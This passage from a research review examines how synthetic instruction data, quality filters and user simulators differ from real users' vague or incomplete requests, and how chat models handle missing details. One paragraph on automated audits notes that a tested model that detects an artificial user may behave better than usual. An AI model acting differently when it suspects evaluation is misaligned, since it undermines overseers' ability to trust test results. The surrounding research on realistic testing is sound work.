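On this scale, an underspecified request is low-quality almost by definition. "Improve this" would probably get one of the two lowest ratings, even though people do send such messages. The lowest level covers both vague and incoherent requests. An incoherent request may just be a generator error, but an assistant has to be able to handle a vague one.

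Xu and colleagues offer other developers several ready-made filters. Four require a rating of "good" or better, one also accepts "average", and another ignores the rating. Most requests in both datasets were rated "average" or higher, so the choice of threshold could greatly affect which requests are kept.

Most of these filters also keep only the longest responses. A clarifying question is usually much shorter than an attempt at the whole task, so even if a vague request passed the quality test and the model asked what the user meant, such a filter would probably discard the exchange.

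Benchmark designers have a similar preference. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes how its researchers built Arena-Hard, a widely used test for chat models, by selecting prompts from crowdsourced data for seven qualities. Zhu and colleagues adapted the criteria for their own data. In their version, a request gets one point for each of these:

- **Specificity:** it asks for a specific output
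- **Domain knowledge:** it covers at least one specific field
- **Complexity:** it has several levels of reasoning, parts or variables
- **Problem-solving:** it requires the AI to solve a problem actively
- **Creativity:** it calls for some creativity
- **Technical accuracy:** the answer has to be technically accurate
- **Real-world application:** it relates to a practical use

None of these criteria directly tests whether the request contains the information needed to answer it. The caregiver's request could score well, because it asks for a specific kind of analysis of a practical problem. A request to translate "good morning" into French would score badly, although it is complete. The criteria therefore favour demanding requests, which are often more detailed but can still lack essential information.

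Zhu and colleagues discarded generated requests that scored below three points out of seven. They explain that specificity, problem-solving and technical accuracy are the most basic criteria, and that requests failing these three "tend to be unclear or ambiguous". They chose a threshold for the total score because they wanted to be more tolerant, so a request that failed only on specificity could still score six and be kept.

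About 0.8 percent of the generated requests scored below three. Zhu and colleagues then filled the final dataset with the highest-scoring requests on each topic, which may have removed further vague requests. But most of the selection probably happened earlier, because all the seeds had full marks and the prompt for writing new requests listed the same seven criteria. About 45 percent of the generated requests got full marks, compared with 4 percent of the messages that Zhu and colleagues scored to find their seeds.

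Developers use benchmarks to decide which data is best. Zhu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both tested their models on Arena-Hard, whose designers selected prompts for specificity, so a model that handles vague requests badly may lose few points on it. Arena-Hard's results have 98.6 percent agreement with the rankings on Chatbot Arena, where visitors type what they like, so the selection seems to make little difference to the overall order of models. The order could still be different on vague requests alone.

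### How much could a filter remove?

The effect of a filter depends on how much more often it rejects underspecified requests than other requests. Let *π* be the underspecified share before filtering. If the filter keeps a fraction *u* of the underspecified requests and a fraction *v* of the rest, then

share afterwards = *πu* / (*πu* + (1 − *π*)*v*).

Suppose that 230 of 1,000 requests are underspecified, matching the 23 percent that Herlihy and colleagues estimated for OpenAssistant. If a hypothetical filter keeps 20 percent of these and 80 percent of the rest, 46 underspecified requests and 616 others remain. The underspecified share falls to about 7 percent, and a second filter with the same rates would bring it below 2 percent.

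Other assumptions give very different results:

| Hypothetical filter | Underspecified share afterwards |
|---|---|
| Keeps 20% of underspecified requests and 80% of the rest | 7% |
| Keeps 50% of underspecified requests and 80% of the rest | 16% |
| Keeps 80% of both | 23% |
| Removes 0.8% of all requests, every one of them underspecified | 22% |

The last row uses the share of requests that Zhu and colleagues discarded for low scores. Even if all those requests had been underspecified, the filter would hardly have changed the total.

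Magpie's rating prompt shows which requests the model should mark down, but not how reliably it does so. In Herlihy and colleagues' template test, GPT-4 caught only 14 percent of the requests that their rule counted as critically underspecified. The share of vague requests before rating is also uncertain, because a model may write more or fewer of them than people do.

These recipes show how vague requests could disappear from synthetic data, but not whether or how often they do. To measure the loss, researchers would have to label the requests before and after each step, using the same definition of underspecification throughout.

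### Why developers filter out vague requests

The best argument for filtering out vague requests is that pairing one with a single arbitrary answer may teach a model to guess. In the invented example from the start, polishing the prose was the most likely goal behind "Improve this", but 60 percent of users wanted something else. If the model that writes the training answers always polishes the prose, a model trained on them will learn to do the same without asking.

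Xu and colleagues generated their answers by always taking the model's most probable next word, so the same request always got the same answer. More random answers would give the new model different guesses to train on, but still no examples of an assistant asking what the user wanted or mentioning that it had made an assumption.

Filtering also removes mistakes by the generator. When one of the Self-Instruct researchers checked 200 generated instructions, 8 percent did not describe a valid task. A rating model can remove many such failures with little effort, so losing some usable vague requests may seem acceptable.

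Some evidence suggests that filtering helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of clarity. Xu and colleagues got better benchmark results from 300,000 filtered examples than from 300,000 unfiltered ones. The filters also selected for longer responses and removed responses that a separate model had scored badly, so clearer requests may have contributed little to the improvement.

The argument about guessing is much weaker when a competent reader can infer what is missing, for example that a shortened letter should stay in English. If a filter removes such requests, the model is trained on fewer examples of correct inference.

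Even when the assistant can't infer what a vague request leaves out, the developer could keep the request and change the answer so that the assistant asks a question, offers two versions or states its assumption. A vague request makes a bad example when it is paired with an unjustified answer, so a filter that rates only the request can't separate bad examples from useful ones.

### Recipes that stay closer to real requests

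In *DeepThink*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to keep synthetic questions vague while improving the answers. They were working on an assistant for an advertising platform, where users usually asked a brief question, then wanted more detail on things the assistant had mentioned. They describe real questions in specialist fields as "vague and incomplete", partly because users lack the expertise to ask precise ones, and argue that ordinary synthetic questions don't resemble these real questions.

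Li and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo 15 real questions from the platform and had it write about 5,000 new ones in the same style, based on the platform's documents. The model then played both a user and an assistant. After each answer, the simulated user could choose a suggested follow-up, ask something else or stop. A later step rewrote each answer using relevant information from the rest of the conversation.

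If a user asks, "Why isn't my ad showing?" and the simulated conversation goes on to discuss billing and approval, the rewritten answer to the first question could cover both. The training example would then pair a short, incomplete question with an answer that anticipates what the user might need next, which is better than a single guess.

The method works well only if the simulated follow-ups resemble real ones, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. The average question length rose from 10 in the seed set to 18 in the finished dataset, the same as in the Evol-Instruct data that Li and colleagues used for comparison. This suggests that the simulated follow-ups were longer than the opening questions, whereas real users' messages tend to get shorter after the first. Fifteen questions are also a small sample of how people write.

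FineInstructions, by Patel and colleagues, relies much more on real requests, since its templates come from users' queries. A template can preserve an omission, because it has no slot for a detail that the user never mentioned. But if the user was vague about something that has a slot, the web document that fills the template may supply a more specific detail.

Developers can also tell a model to write casually, but this mainly changes the style. "Shorten this letter to 200 words" might become "hey can u get this down to 200 words", which leaves nothing out. To produce realistic omissions, the model has to start with a goal and state only part of it. The recipe of Zhu and colleagues already provides a goal, since it involves imagining a user and a motivation. A developer could change the final prompt so that the user leaves part of the goal unsaid, then check the answer against the full description.

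## Do machine-written requests differ from real ones when compared directly?

The clearest differences are that chat models playing users are friendlier than the people they imitate and more like one another. There is much weaker evidence that they also leave out less information. In the largest comparison, the way users make requests was one of the things models imitated best.

No published study seems to have labeled both a synthetic instruction set and a corpus of real requests for ambiguity, omission or indirectness using the same scheme. Most of the direct evidence comes from user simulators, which are language models that play the user in conversations to test and train assistants. Simulators are given different instructions from the models that write instruction datasets, so their results apply only partly to those datasets.

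### Twenty-four simulated users

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, started with 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. For each conversation, they gave a simulator a GPT-4o-written summary of the user's goal and had it talk to an assistant. They tested 24 simulators: 22 general-purpose models instructed to act as a user, and two models trained for the role.

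The researchers wanted to compare how people behave, whatever the topic, so they didn't compare the messages themselves. Their method had four steps:

1. A language model described the user's behaviour in each conversation without naming the topic.
2. Another model turned each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions got similar numbers.
3. An algorithm sorted the real and simulated conversations together into 500 clusters.
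4. The researchers compared how often real and simulated users fell into each cluster.

Each description covered six facets. Four were broad: how users make requests, how they respond to the assistant, what context they give, and their style. The other two classified what each message does, such as informing, asking or thanking.

The clusters made sense to people. Fifteen annotators saw sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, and picked the odd one out 86.7 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing.

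### What the scores mean

Mehri and colleagues measured the gap with Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let *P* be the share of real users in a cluster, *Q* the share of simulated users, and *M* the average of the two. Then, adding up over all clusters,

JS = ½ Σ *P* ln(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* ln(*Q*/*M*).

The score ranges from 0, if the shares match in every cluster, to ln 2 (about 0.693), if no cluster contains both real and simulated users.

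Suppose there are only two clusters, terse and chatty, and that 80 percent of real users and 20 percent of simulated users are terse. The average is 50 percent in each cluster, so the first sum is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. The second sum is the same by symmetry, so the score is 0.193. If the split were 60/40 for real users and 40/60 for simulated users, the score would be 0.02. It would be 0.25 for 84/16 and 16/84, and 0.47 for 94/6 and 6/94.

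Those last three values are close to the actual results:

| Who played the user | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on WildChat | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

For the first row, the researchers matched each conversation with one in which a different WildChat user had a similar goal. These scores are about as low as they could be, because with 5,000 conversations on each side and 500 clusters, chance alone would produce a score of roughly 0.025 even if both groups behaved identically.

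The best simulators therefore differed from real users much more than real users differed from one another, especially in writing. UserLM-8b had the best writing score, but Mehri and colleagues warn that its training data overlapped with their test conversations.

The size of the gap depends on the method. When Mehri and colleagues used the raw text of the users' messages instead of the descriptions, Gemini's scores fell to 0.109 for coding and 0.290 for writing. They argue that shared topics and vocabulary make the raw messages look misleadingly similar. That is plausible, but the descriptions could also exaggerate small differences. For example, a user who types "thanks" once may be described as "friendly".

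The assistants also differed. The real users talked to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, while the simulators talked to a much newer Qwen model. An assistant that makes fewer mistakes gets fewer corrections from both real and simulated users.

### Too many thanks

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, Mehri and colleagues looked for terms that were typical of three kinds of cluster:

- **Balanced clusters:** asking for alternatives, rejecting a proposed solution and pointing out errors. Gemini reproduced these well.
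- **Mostly real users:** terse, authoritative and transactional messages. Gemini rarely produced these.
- **Mostly simulated users:** enthusiasm, friendliness, thanks, greetings and farewells. Real users rarely did this.

This fits the ChatGPT prompts that Šekrst and Karlić labelled, in which only about one request in nine had a politeness marker by 2025. A user simulated by Gemini is more likely to greet the assistant before asking for help with a broken script and praise the fix afterwards, while a real user pastes the error message.

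The terms for behaviour that Gemini missed also include "highly exhaustive". The list gives no context, but the describing model had to note whether requests were exhaustive, so the term probably refers to users who gave every detail. If so, Gemini missed some of the most complete requests as well as the tersest ones.

Different simulators also tend to resemble each other. The score was below 0.10 in 30 percent of comparisons between two simulators, and no simulator came nearly that close to real users. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua found something similar in replies to Reddit posts. Text from GPT-4o-mini was highly predictable to Qwen3-8B, a model from a different company, while people's comments were less predictable and varied much more. A developer who uses several models to write a dataset may therefore get less variety than expected.

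### Requests were among the closest matches

If models wrote much more complete requests than people do, the gap should be especially large in the requests facet. The describing model had to report how specified the requests were, what they left out, and whether the user gave commands or relied on cues such as pasting an error without asking for a fix. But this facet had some of the smallest gaps. Here are the figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro, beside the scores for two groups of real users:

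| Facet | Coding: real users | Coding: Gemini | Writing: real users | Writing: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.039 | 0.126 | 0.029 | 0.354 |
| Context | 0.029 | 0.202 | 0.023 | 0.327 |
| Responses to the assistant | 0.032 | 0.279 | 0.030 | 0.494 |
| Function of each message | 0.026 | 0.425 | 0.025 | 0.551 |
| Communication style | 0.028 | 0.550 | 0.023 | 0.605 |
| Type of act, from a list of 12 | 0.321 | 0.676 | 0.331 | 0.684 |

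In coding, Gemini's gap for style was more than four times its gap for requests, and the other general-purpose simulators showed the same broad pattern. This is the best evidence against the idea that machine-written requests are unrealistic mainly because they are too complete and direct. The last row is harder to interpret because even real users differed a lot from one another on that facet.

One of its three weaknesses is that the researchers instructed the simulators to behave this way. In the prompt, they told the simulators that users tend to be lazy because typing takes effort, and to split information across messages instead of giving everything at the start. The prompt had no instructions about being curt or leaving out thanks. The simulators may have done better on requests partly because the researchers had told them what real requests are like.

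Some of the underspecification also came from the goals, which GPT-4o had summarised without the details. If the user with the cover letter had asked for 200 words, the summary might only mention shortening a letter for a job application. A simulator given that summary can't include the limit, so its request looks underspecified even if it omits nothing from the summary. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries may have removed context that the original users had.

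Finally, the score can't rule out a large difference in how often real and simulated requests omit essential details. Suppose 23 percent of real requests are critically underspecified, and the clusters separate only those requests from the rest. The score would be 0.087 if the simulator never wrote an underspecified request, and 0.088 if 64 percent of its requests were underspecified. Both are lower than Gemini's 0.126 for coding requests, so Gemini's score is compatible with either rate.

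### Training a model to be the user

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tried to make a user simulator more realistic by training it on 343,951 real English conversations from WildChat. Developers normally train a model to write the assistant's side of a conversation, but this one learned to write the user's side, given the conversation so far and a general summary of the user's goal. It also learned when to end the conversation. The larger of their two models, UserLM-8b, is small by current standards, with eight billion parameters.

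They compared it with models that had only been told to act as a user:

| Who wrote the user's messages | Variety of opening messages | Words shared with the goal | Detector's confidence that a person wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 94.01% | 1.68% | 90.15% |
| UserLM-8b | 94.55% | 2.69% | 80.21% |
| GPT-4o | 74.42% | 7.68% | 3.31% |

The first measure compares the words in different opening messages, and a higher score means less overlap. GPT-4o's openings shared noticeably more words with each other than people's did, even though it was prompted to be brief and make occasional typos.

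Naous and colleagues use the second measure to test whether a simulator reveals its goal gradually and in its own words. Either behavior could produce a low figure. For example, a user who rephrases the entire goal in the first message would share few words with the summary but leave nothing out. The figure shows that GPT-4o copied more from its instructions, which is a reason to expect more explicit requests from it, but the measure doesn't count omissions.

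Training worked better when it started from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, than from one that had already been instruction-tuned. Naous and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to real users' messages. Among the models that started from an instruction-tuned version, the larger did worse than the smaller, with a perplexity of 27.25 against 18.45. Mehri and colleagues also found a small advantage for a base model without any user training. In writing, the base version of Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.557 and the instruction-tuned version 0.609.

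Naous and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning relies on synthetic data that differs greatly from how users behave, while base models are trained on a lot of ordinary human writing. This would support the suspicion that synthetic requests are unrealistic, but there is another explanation. Instruction tuning mainly teaches a model to write good answers, so a model trained to be thorough and polite may stay that way when it plays the user, even if every request in its training data came from a real person.

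### A harder user, but not simply a vaguer one

Naous and colleagues also tested a GPT-4o assistant on 65 coding and mathematics problems posed by simulated users. The assistant scored 74.6 percent when GPT-4o played the user too, and 57.4 percent when UserLM-8b did.

It is tempting to attribute the 17-point fall to vaguer requests. UserLM-8b did reveal somewhat less, conveying about 76 percent of the information in the problem, compared with 85 percent for GPT-4o. But it differed in other ways too:

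- It was much more likely to repeat information the assistant already had.
- It varied more in pace. Its conversations ranged from about two to seven turns, while GPT-4o's ranged from four to just over five.
- It added demands that weren't in the original problem. Its score on this measure was 43.8 percent, against 1.1 percent for GPT-4o.

The added demands included example test cases, function names, and bans on certain built-in commands. These make a request more specific, and some also make the task harder. An assistant could fail because the user withheld a detail, because the user added an awkward rule, or because a small model garbled the problem. The experiment can't separate these causes.

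Real people didn't bring the same problems to the assistant, either. UserLM-8b writes more like a person on several measures, which makes 57.4 percent a more plausible estimate than 74.6, but doesn't show that real users would get 57.4.

### Volunteering information

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) also tested whether simulators can withhold information when clearly told to. Seven models played customers in 375 tasks involving telecoms, airlines, shops and banks. Each customer's private instructions included a rule not to give a piece of information until the agent asked for it.

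Breaking this rule was the most common failure. The researchers counted 480 cases in about 2,600 conversations, compared with 134 cases in which the customer abandoned or changed the goal. One simulated customer opened with a name and phone number before the agent had asked for anything.

Real customers also volunteer information before they're asked. Someone who calls a phone company may well start with their account number to save time. Jain and Sandhu measured whether simulators followed instructions, which they note isn't the same as being realistic. They did find that telling a model to withhold information often isn't enough, which matters for developers who hope to get realistic omissions this way.

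It also shows that over-informative users can go unnoticed when only success rates are compared. Agents succeeded almost as often when the customer said too much, with an average difference of 4 points. But in successful conversations with these customers, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked slightly fewer questions, because it had less to find out.

### Can people tell the difference?

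Machine-written requests are hard to tell from real ones, at least when the model has good examples to copy. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) had three people compare prompts on contested political topics. Each set contained a real prompt from a chat log, one written by Claude Opus 4.8, and one that filled a slot in a template such as "What is your opinion on [X]?" The three prompts in a set had the same topic, task and political stance. The annotators ranked them by how likely a real person would be to type them, with ties allowed.

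Annotators ranked prompts in 120 sets by how human they seemed, with 1 as the most human. The average rank was 1.25 for real prompts, 1.26 for model-written ones and 1.53 for templated ones. Agreement between annotators was low (0.21, where 1 is perfect), so they may often have been guessing. But they did notice the templates, so the near-tie between real and model-written prompts isn't just noise.

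This seems to conflict with the GPT-4o result, where the detector almost never classified the model's messages as human. But Claude Opus 4.8 is a much newer model, and it had detailed instructions and 20 real prompts to imitate. Software can also detect statistical patterns that people don't notice, so a synthetic request may look natural to a developer who reads a sample and still be easy for a model to recognise.

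In automated audits, one model plays a user to test another for bad behaviour. If the tested model detects that its user is artificial, it may behave better than usual. In a 2026 experiment, researchers tried to fix this with generators trained on real WildChat prompts. A judging model had to pick out the artificial opening message from a pair. It chose wrongly 23 percent of the time when the message came from the usual method and 47 percent of the time when it came from a generator, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

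Better wording made a single message look real, but it didn't make the full conversations more convincing, because the user's behaviour throughout was implausible. The judge still noticed the suspicious scenarios and the unnatural way they escalated.

### Comparisons of single requests

Chalkidis also ran something close to the missing comparison. Two people read 150 prompts, 50 of each kind, and identified the topic, the task and the user's political stance. Chalkidis then measured how well their answers matched the intended labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

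| What the readers identified | Real prompts | Model-written prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Stance | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Topic | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The first two rows suggest that model-written requests make their purpose clearer, but the two sets of prompts were labeled differently. Each model-written prompt was labeled with the task the model had been told to express. For the real prompts, a model proposed a label and Chalkidis corrected it, so a mismatch could mean that the prompt was unclear or that the label was debatable. One disputed real prompt was about whether mass immigration is generally beneficial to the host country. Readers took it as a request for information, while Chalkidis counted it as a request for an opinion. For writing tasks, where the categories are easier to separate, the real prompts scored 0.97 and the model-written ones 0.96.

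The model-written prompts were less clear about their topic than the real ones. Some asked about "the war" without saying which war, although the instructions explicitly required every prompt to be self-contained. This omission is unusual because someone asking about a war in the news can often count on others to know which one they mean. Models can produce underspecified requests by accident, but they may not leave out the same things people do.

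*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compared 1,000 real searches of the Danish National Encyclopedia with three synthetic sets of the same size. Although these are search queries rather than chatbot instructions, they show what can go wrong when a model imitates brevity. Half the real queries were about five words or shorter, and a typical one was "Human anatomy" in Danish. GPT-5.2 wrote longer questions based on the encyclopedia's articles, and an older model then compressed them into keywords, such as the Danish for "impressionism French painting 19th-century style".

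That query looks like something a person would type, but it keeps most of the original question's detail. A real user might have typed only "impressionism". Rewriting finished instructions in a casual style also keeps most of their detail.

The difference affected how well the search system seemed to work. Hussain and Nielbo report that, judging by the synthetic queries, a language model would have to expand or rewrite over 90 percent of searches to get good results, but only 27.8 percent of real searches needed this help. The two figures don't seem to come from the same test. A real search counted as needing help if ordinary search found nothing. On the synthetic keyword queries, the best rewriting method found sources for about 94 percent, and ordinary search for about 61 percent. By the test for real searches, about 39 percent of these queries would have needed help, which is still more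 than 27.8 percent, but a much smaller gap than the reported figures suggest.

Real queries were also the easier ones for ordinary search, because a bare topic often matches the title of an article.

*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a direct comparison. It used a single model to rate the clarity of requests in two large training mixtures, Tulu and SmolTalk. In both, the model rated more than 80 percent of requests "good" or "excellent" and about 10 percent "poor" or "very poor". Tulu includes requests from WildChat and OpenAssistant, while SmolTalk relies more on synthetic conversations, so the similar figures might suggest that real and synthetic requests are about equally clear.

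But Tulu also contains a lot of synthetic data, and the developers of both mixtures had filtered out low-quality examples. The ratings also aren't quite comparable, because the judge saw the whole exchange in longer conversations, so a vague opening could get a good rating if the user clarified it later. Longer conversations make up about 70 percent of SmolTalk and 5 percent of Tulu. Djuhera and colleagues have published their ratings with identifiers from the original datasets, which should let other researchers compare the WildChat requests with the model-written ones.

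Zhu and colleagues, who built SynthQuestions, reported vocabulary diversity scores for 15 datasets. WildChat, which contains real user requests, scored highest at 86.58, but LMSYS-Chat-1M, also real, scored 59.94, lower than the synthetic Alpaca's 64.08. The ranges for human and synthetic datasets overlap heavily. Varied vocabulary is therefore a poor sign that requests came from real people, and an even poorer sign of what those requests leave out.

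### From simulators to instruction datasets

Simulator studies give the model the same goals that real users had, so a difference in behaviour can't come from a different mix of tasks. This is an advantage over simply comparing instruction datasets, where the tasks usually differ as well.

The extra thanks and farewells mostly appear in later messages, which single-exchange datasets such as Alpaca don't have. The results for opening messages apply better to these datasets. If GPT-4o writes similar openings even when given thousands of different goals, it will probably do the same when it writes instructions with less guidance.

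The similarity between simulated and real users' requests is the finding that carries over least to synthetic instruction datasets. The simulators had a goal, an instruction to be lazy and several turns to add details, whereas the SynthQuestions prompt and Magpie's quality ratings favour complete requests. The simulators' results show that a model can write incomplete requests, but not that it will when the prompt or filter favours complete ones. I expect omissions to be rarer in filtered datasets than in simulated conversations, but nobody seems to have counted them in both.

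Magpie is a special case because its model got no instructions about what to write. Naous and colleagues tested something similar by measuring perplexity without supplying a goal. On conversations from PRISM, a separate collection of real chats, a small instruction-tuned Llama 3 had a perplexity of 40.25, compared with 14.92 for UserLM-8b. Magpie's larger dataset came from the same kind of model as that Llama. Real users' messages are evidently unlike what such a model would write by itself. But perplexity rises with anything unexpected, including typos, unusual topics and abrupt wording, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from missing information.

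Counting the underspecified requests from each source would not take much data. If 23 percent of real opening requests and 15 percent of synthetic ones were critically underspecified, about 375 requests from each source would give researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Labellers should not know which source each request came from.

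## What do models do when a request says less than the user means?

Models usually answer at once and fill any gap with a guess, often without mentioning it. In an October 2026 test of agents that operate a phone, the best agent obtained less than half of the details that only the user could supply. Indirect wording seems to give models less trouble than missing information, although the most direct tests of it used models that are now old.

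### Do models recognise an indirect request?

In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) wrote 30 chatbot messages that each implied more than they stated. Ten implied a question, ten asked indirectly for guidance, and ten mainly expressed a feeling. By their rules, "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" is a request for guidance, while "I feel so relieved today" calls for a friendly acknowledgement. Fifty-one people and five models sorted the messages into these three classes.

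| Model | Messages on which it matched the most common human label |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-4 | 22 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 |
| Llama 2 7B | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10 |

Random guessing would match about 10, so GPT-3.5 did no better than chance. GPT-4o's four mismatches may not all be mistakes, because people also disagreed with each other. On a typical message, 72 percent chose the most common label.

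Sorting messages is easier than replying to them well, because the sorting instructions tell the model to look for an implied meaning. Hota and Jokinen therefore had 84 people rate models' replies from 1 to 5. The models answered each message twice, once with a short description of its class and once without. Replies written with the description scored 0.2 to 0.4 points higher for relevance, depending on the class. Without the description, then, the models were probably not making full use of the implied meaning.

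When another group saw the two versions side by side, they preferred the one written with the description 67.6 percent of the time. But the researchers picked these ten pairs from cases where the earlier ratings differed by more than two points, so the preference would probably be weaker for typical replies.

A Korean test separates understanding from a general preference for literal readings. In *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025) put the same sentence into two situations. For example, a husband who tells his wife "It's nice outside" after she asks about the weather is giving her information. If she says it to him after he has spent the day on the sofa, she is suggesting that they go out. Models had to pick the speaker's intention from four options, one of which fitted the other situation.

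| | Direct uses | Indirect uses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.7% | 58.1% |
| Mistral-large | 83.6% | 55.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2% | 74.7% |
| 52 Korean adults | 75.2% | 80.1% |

GPT-4 and Mistral-large beat the human participants on direct uses and fell far behind them on indirect ones. A model that leans towards the literal reading in every situation would produce this pattern, because the literal reading is correct half the time. Claude 3 Opus's balance between direct and indirect uses was closer to that of the human participants, but its overall score was only about two points higher than Mistral-large's, so these two models differed mainly in which reading they favoured.

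Statements that worked as requests were the hardest type. Claude 3 Opus understood 63 percent of them, Mistral-large 38 percent and the human participants 72 percent. Some of the official answers are doubtful, however. In one item, a restaurant employee tells people waiting outside, "It's sold out", and the official answer is that the employee is suggesting they eat elsewhere. All 52 participants and all 12 models took it as information, so the official answer is probably wrong. By contrast, when someone pointed at an air conditioner and said, "It's too cold", 51 participants and 10 models recognised it as a request.

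The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The evidence on newer models comes from tasks that require acting on a request, and most of them involve missing information.

### Who sorts out misunderstandings?

Chatbots leave most of this work to their users, according to *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat logs with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person played the assistant and helped with tasks such as hotel bookings. GPT-4o-mini labelled each message by its function.

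| Share of that speaker's messages | Chatbot as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for or offers clarification | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User asks for or offers clarification | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User rewords an earlier request | 5% | 4% |

In the first row, chatbots clarify a third as often as their own users, which Shaikh and colleagues summarise as language models clarifying a third as often as humans. People who played the assistant clarified in 2 percent of their messages, the same rate as the chatbots.

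These human assistants did ask many more follow-up questions, which seek more information without suggesting that anything was unclear. Chatbot users asked 15.6 times as many follow-ups as their assistants, while users with a human assistant asked only 1.7 times as many. A question such as "What price range would you like?" could plausibly be labeled a follow-up or a clarification, and the researchers who checked the labels at first disagreed mostly about this distinction. If the two types were combined, the human assistants would probably ask for missing details far more often than the chatbots.

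Part of this difference comes from the tasks. A hotel booking requires a date, but a chatbot can write an essay without knowing who will read it.

When a model gives more than the user asked for, it is often hedging. A chatbot asked for help with a story might offer both a plan and a finished story because it isn't clear which the user wants. Skimming both may take the user less effort than answering a clarifying question, but the user can also end up with a long reply to correct.

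In WildChat, users were more likely to signal a misunderstanding if their previous message had also signalled one. The chance was 12 percent at the start and 30 percent after such a message. The first failure may have caused the second, but a difficult or very vague task could have caused both.

Shaikh and colleagues used their labels to build a benchmark called Rifts, which contains 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. A model trained on the logs used each opening message to predict what the user would do after the reply. If it predicted that the user would correct or clarify something, the assistant under test should ask a clarifying question. If it predicted that the user would follow up, the assistant should ask a follow-up question first. Otherwise, the assistant should just answer.

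Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 23 percent on average, below the 33 percent expected from choosing at random. They almost never asked a question, so they behaved correctly on 96 percent of the messages that needed no question but only 2 percent of those that needed one.

A higher score on Rifts doesn't necessarily show better judgment. The benchmark has about equal numbers of messages from four groups, two of which call for a clarifying question. An assistant that never asked anything would score about 25 percent, and one that always asked for clarification would score about 50 percent. The best result Shaikh and colleagues report is 54 percent, from a small Llama model that received a hint whenever their predictor flagged likely trouble.

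Some of the clarifying questions that Rifts rewards also seem unnecessary. "I need to remove a heart" needs clarification, since the user could mean a shape in a picture or an organ. But the benchmark also rewards a clarifying question in response to "What causes tailbone pain?", though a list of common causes would satisfy many people.

### What happens when the details arrive later?

A user who leaves something out can add it in the next message. Laban and colleagues tested how well this works by splitting complete benchmark tasks across several messages. One example is a school math problem about Jay, who is making snowballs for a fight. The first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

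If Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and the problem mentions melting only at the end, a model that has already worked out an answer will have divided 60 by 20 and got three hours. But eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and the right answer is five hours. The model has to abandon its earlier answer to reach it.

The full experiment covered 600 tasks in six areas, including programming, database queries and summaries. Fifteen models attempted each task ten times in each condition. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one detail per message. On average, models scored 39 percent lower when the details arrived one at a time than when they received the original task.

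Rewording the tasks had little to do with the drop, because models kept 95 percent of their original performance when they got all the pieces as a list in one message. GPT-4o's results on four of the task types show the effect of each arrangement:

| How GPT-4o received the task | Average score |
|---|---|
| The original, in one message | 93.0 |
| All the pieces, in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
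| One piece per message, repeating earlier pieces each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 76.6 |

The second and last rows both end with a message that contains every detail, but the scores differ by 14 points. The earlier conversation, which includes the model's own premature answers, must have made the task harder. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to propose a full solution too early and then build on it. Longer replies contained more assumptions, which the models could later confuse with the user's requirements. Reasoning models such as o3 did no better, and their replies were a third longer. If a conversation has gone wrong, the user may therefore do better to start a new one with every detail in the first message.

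Laban and colleagues divide the drop into lost ability and lost reliability. They measure ability by the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on a task, which is roughly how well it does on a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the details arrived one at a time, ability fell by 16 percent and unreliability rose by 112 percent. They conclude that the models can usually still do the tasks, but much less consistently.

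That division depends heavily on the measure. In four of the six areas, an answer is either right or wrong. Suppose a model solves such a task in all ten runs when it gets the whole task, and in five of ten when it gets the task in pieces. The 90th percentile of its scores is 100 in both cases, while the 10th falls from 100 to 0. The measure counts the whole loss as unreliability, although it would be just as accurate to say the model's chance of success has halved.

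The simulation made the task easier for the models in some ways. The user supplied every detail if the conversation went on long enough, and the conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so earlier wrong answers didn't count against it. Laban and colleagues therefore expect real losses to be larger. GPT-4o's lower scores with UserLM-8b, a simulator trained on real users' messages, also suggest this. On the other hand, the model had no warning that more details were coming, whereas a real user might say, "I'll give you the numbers in a moment."

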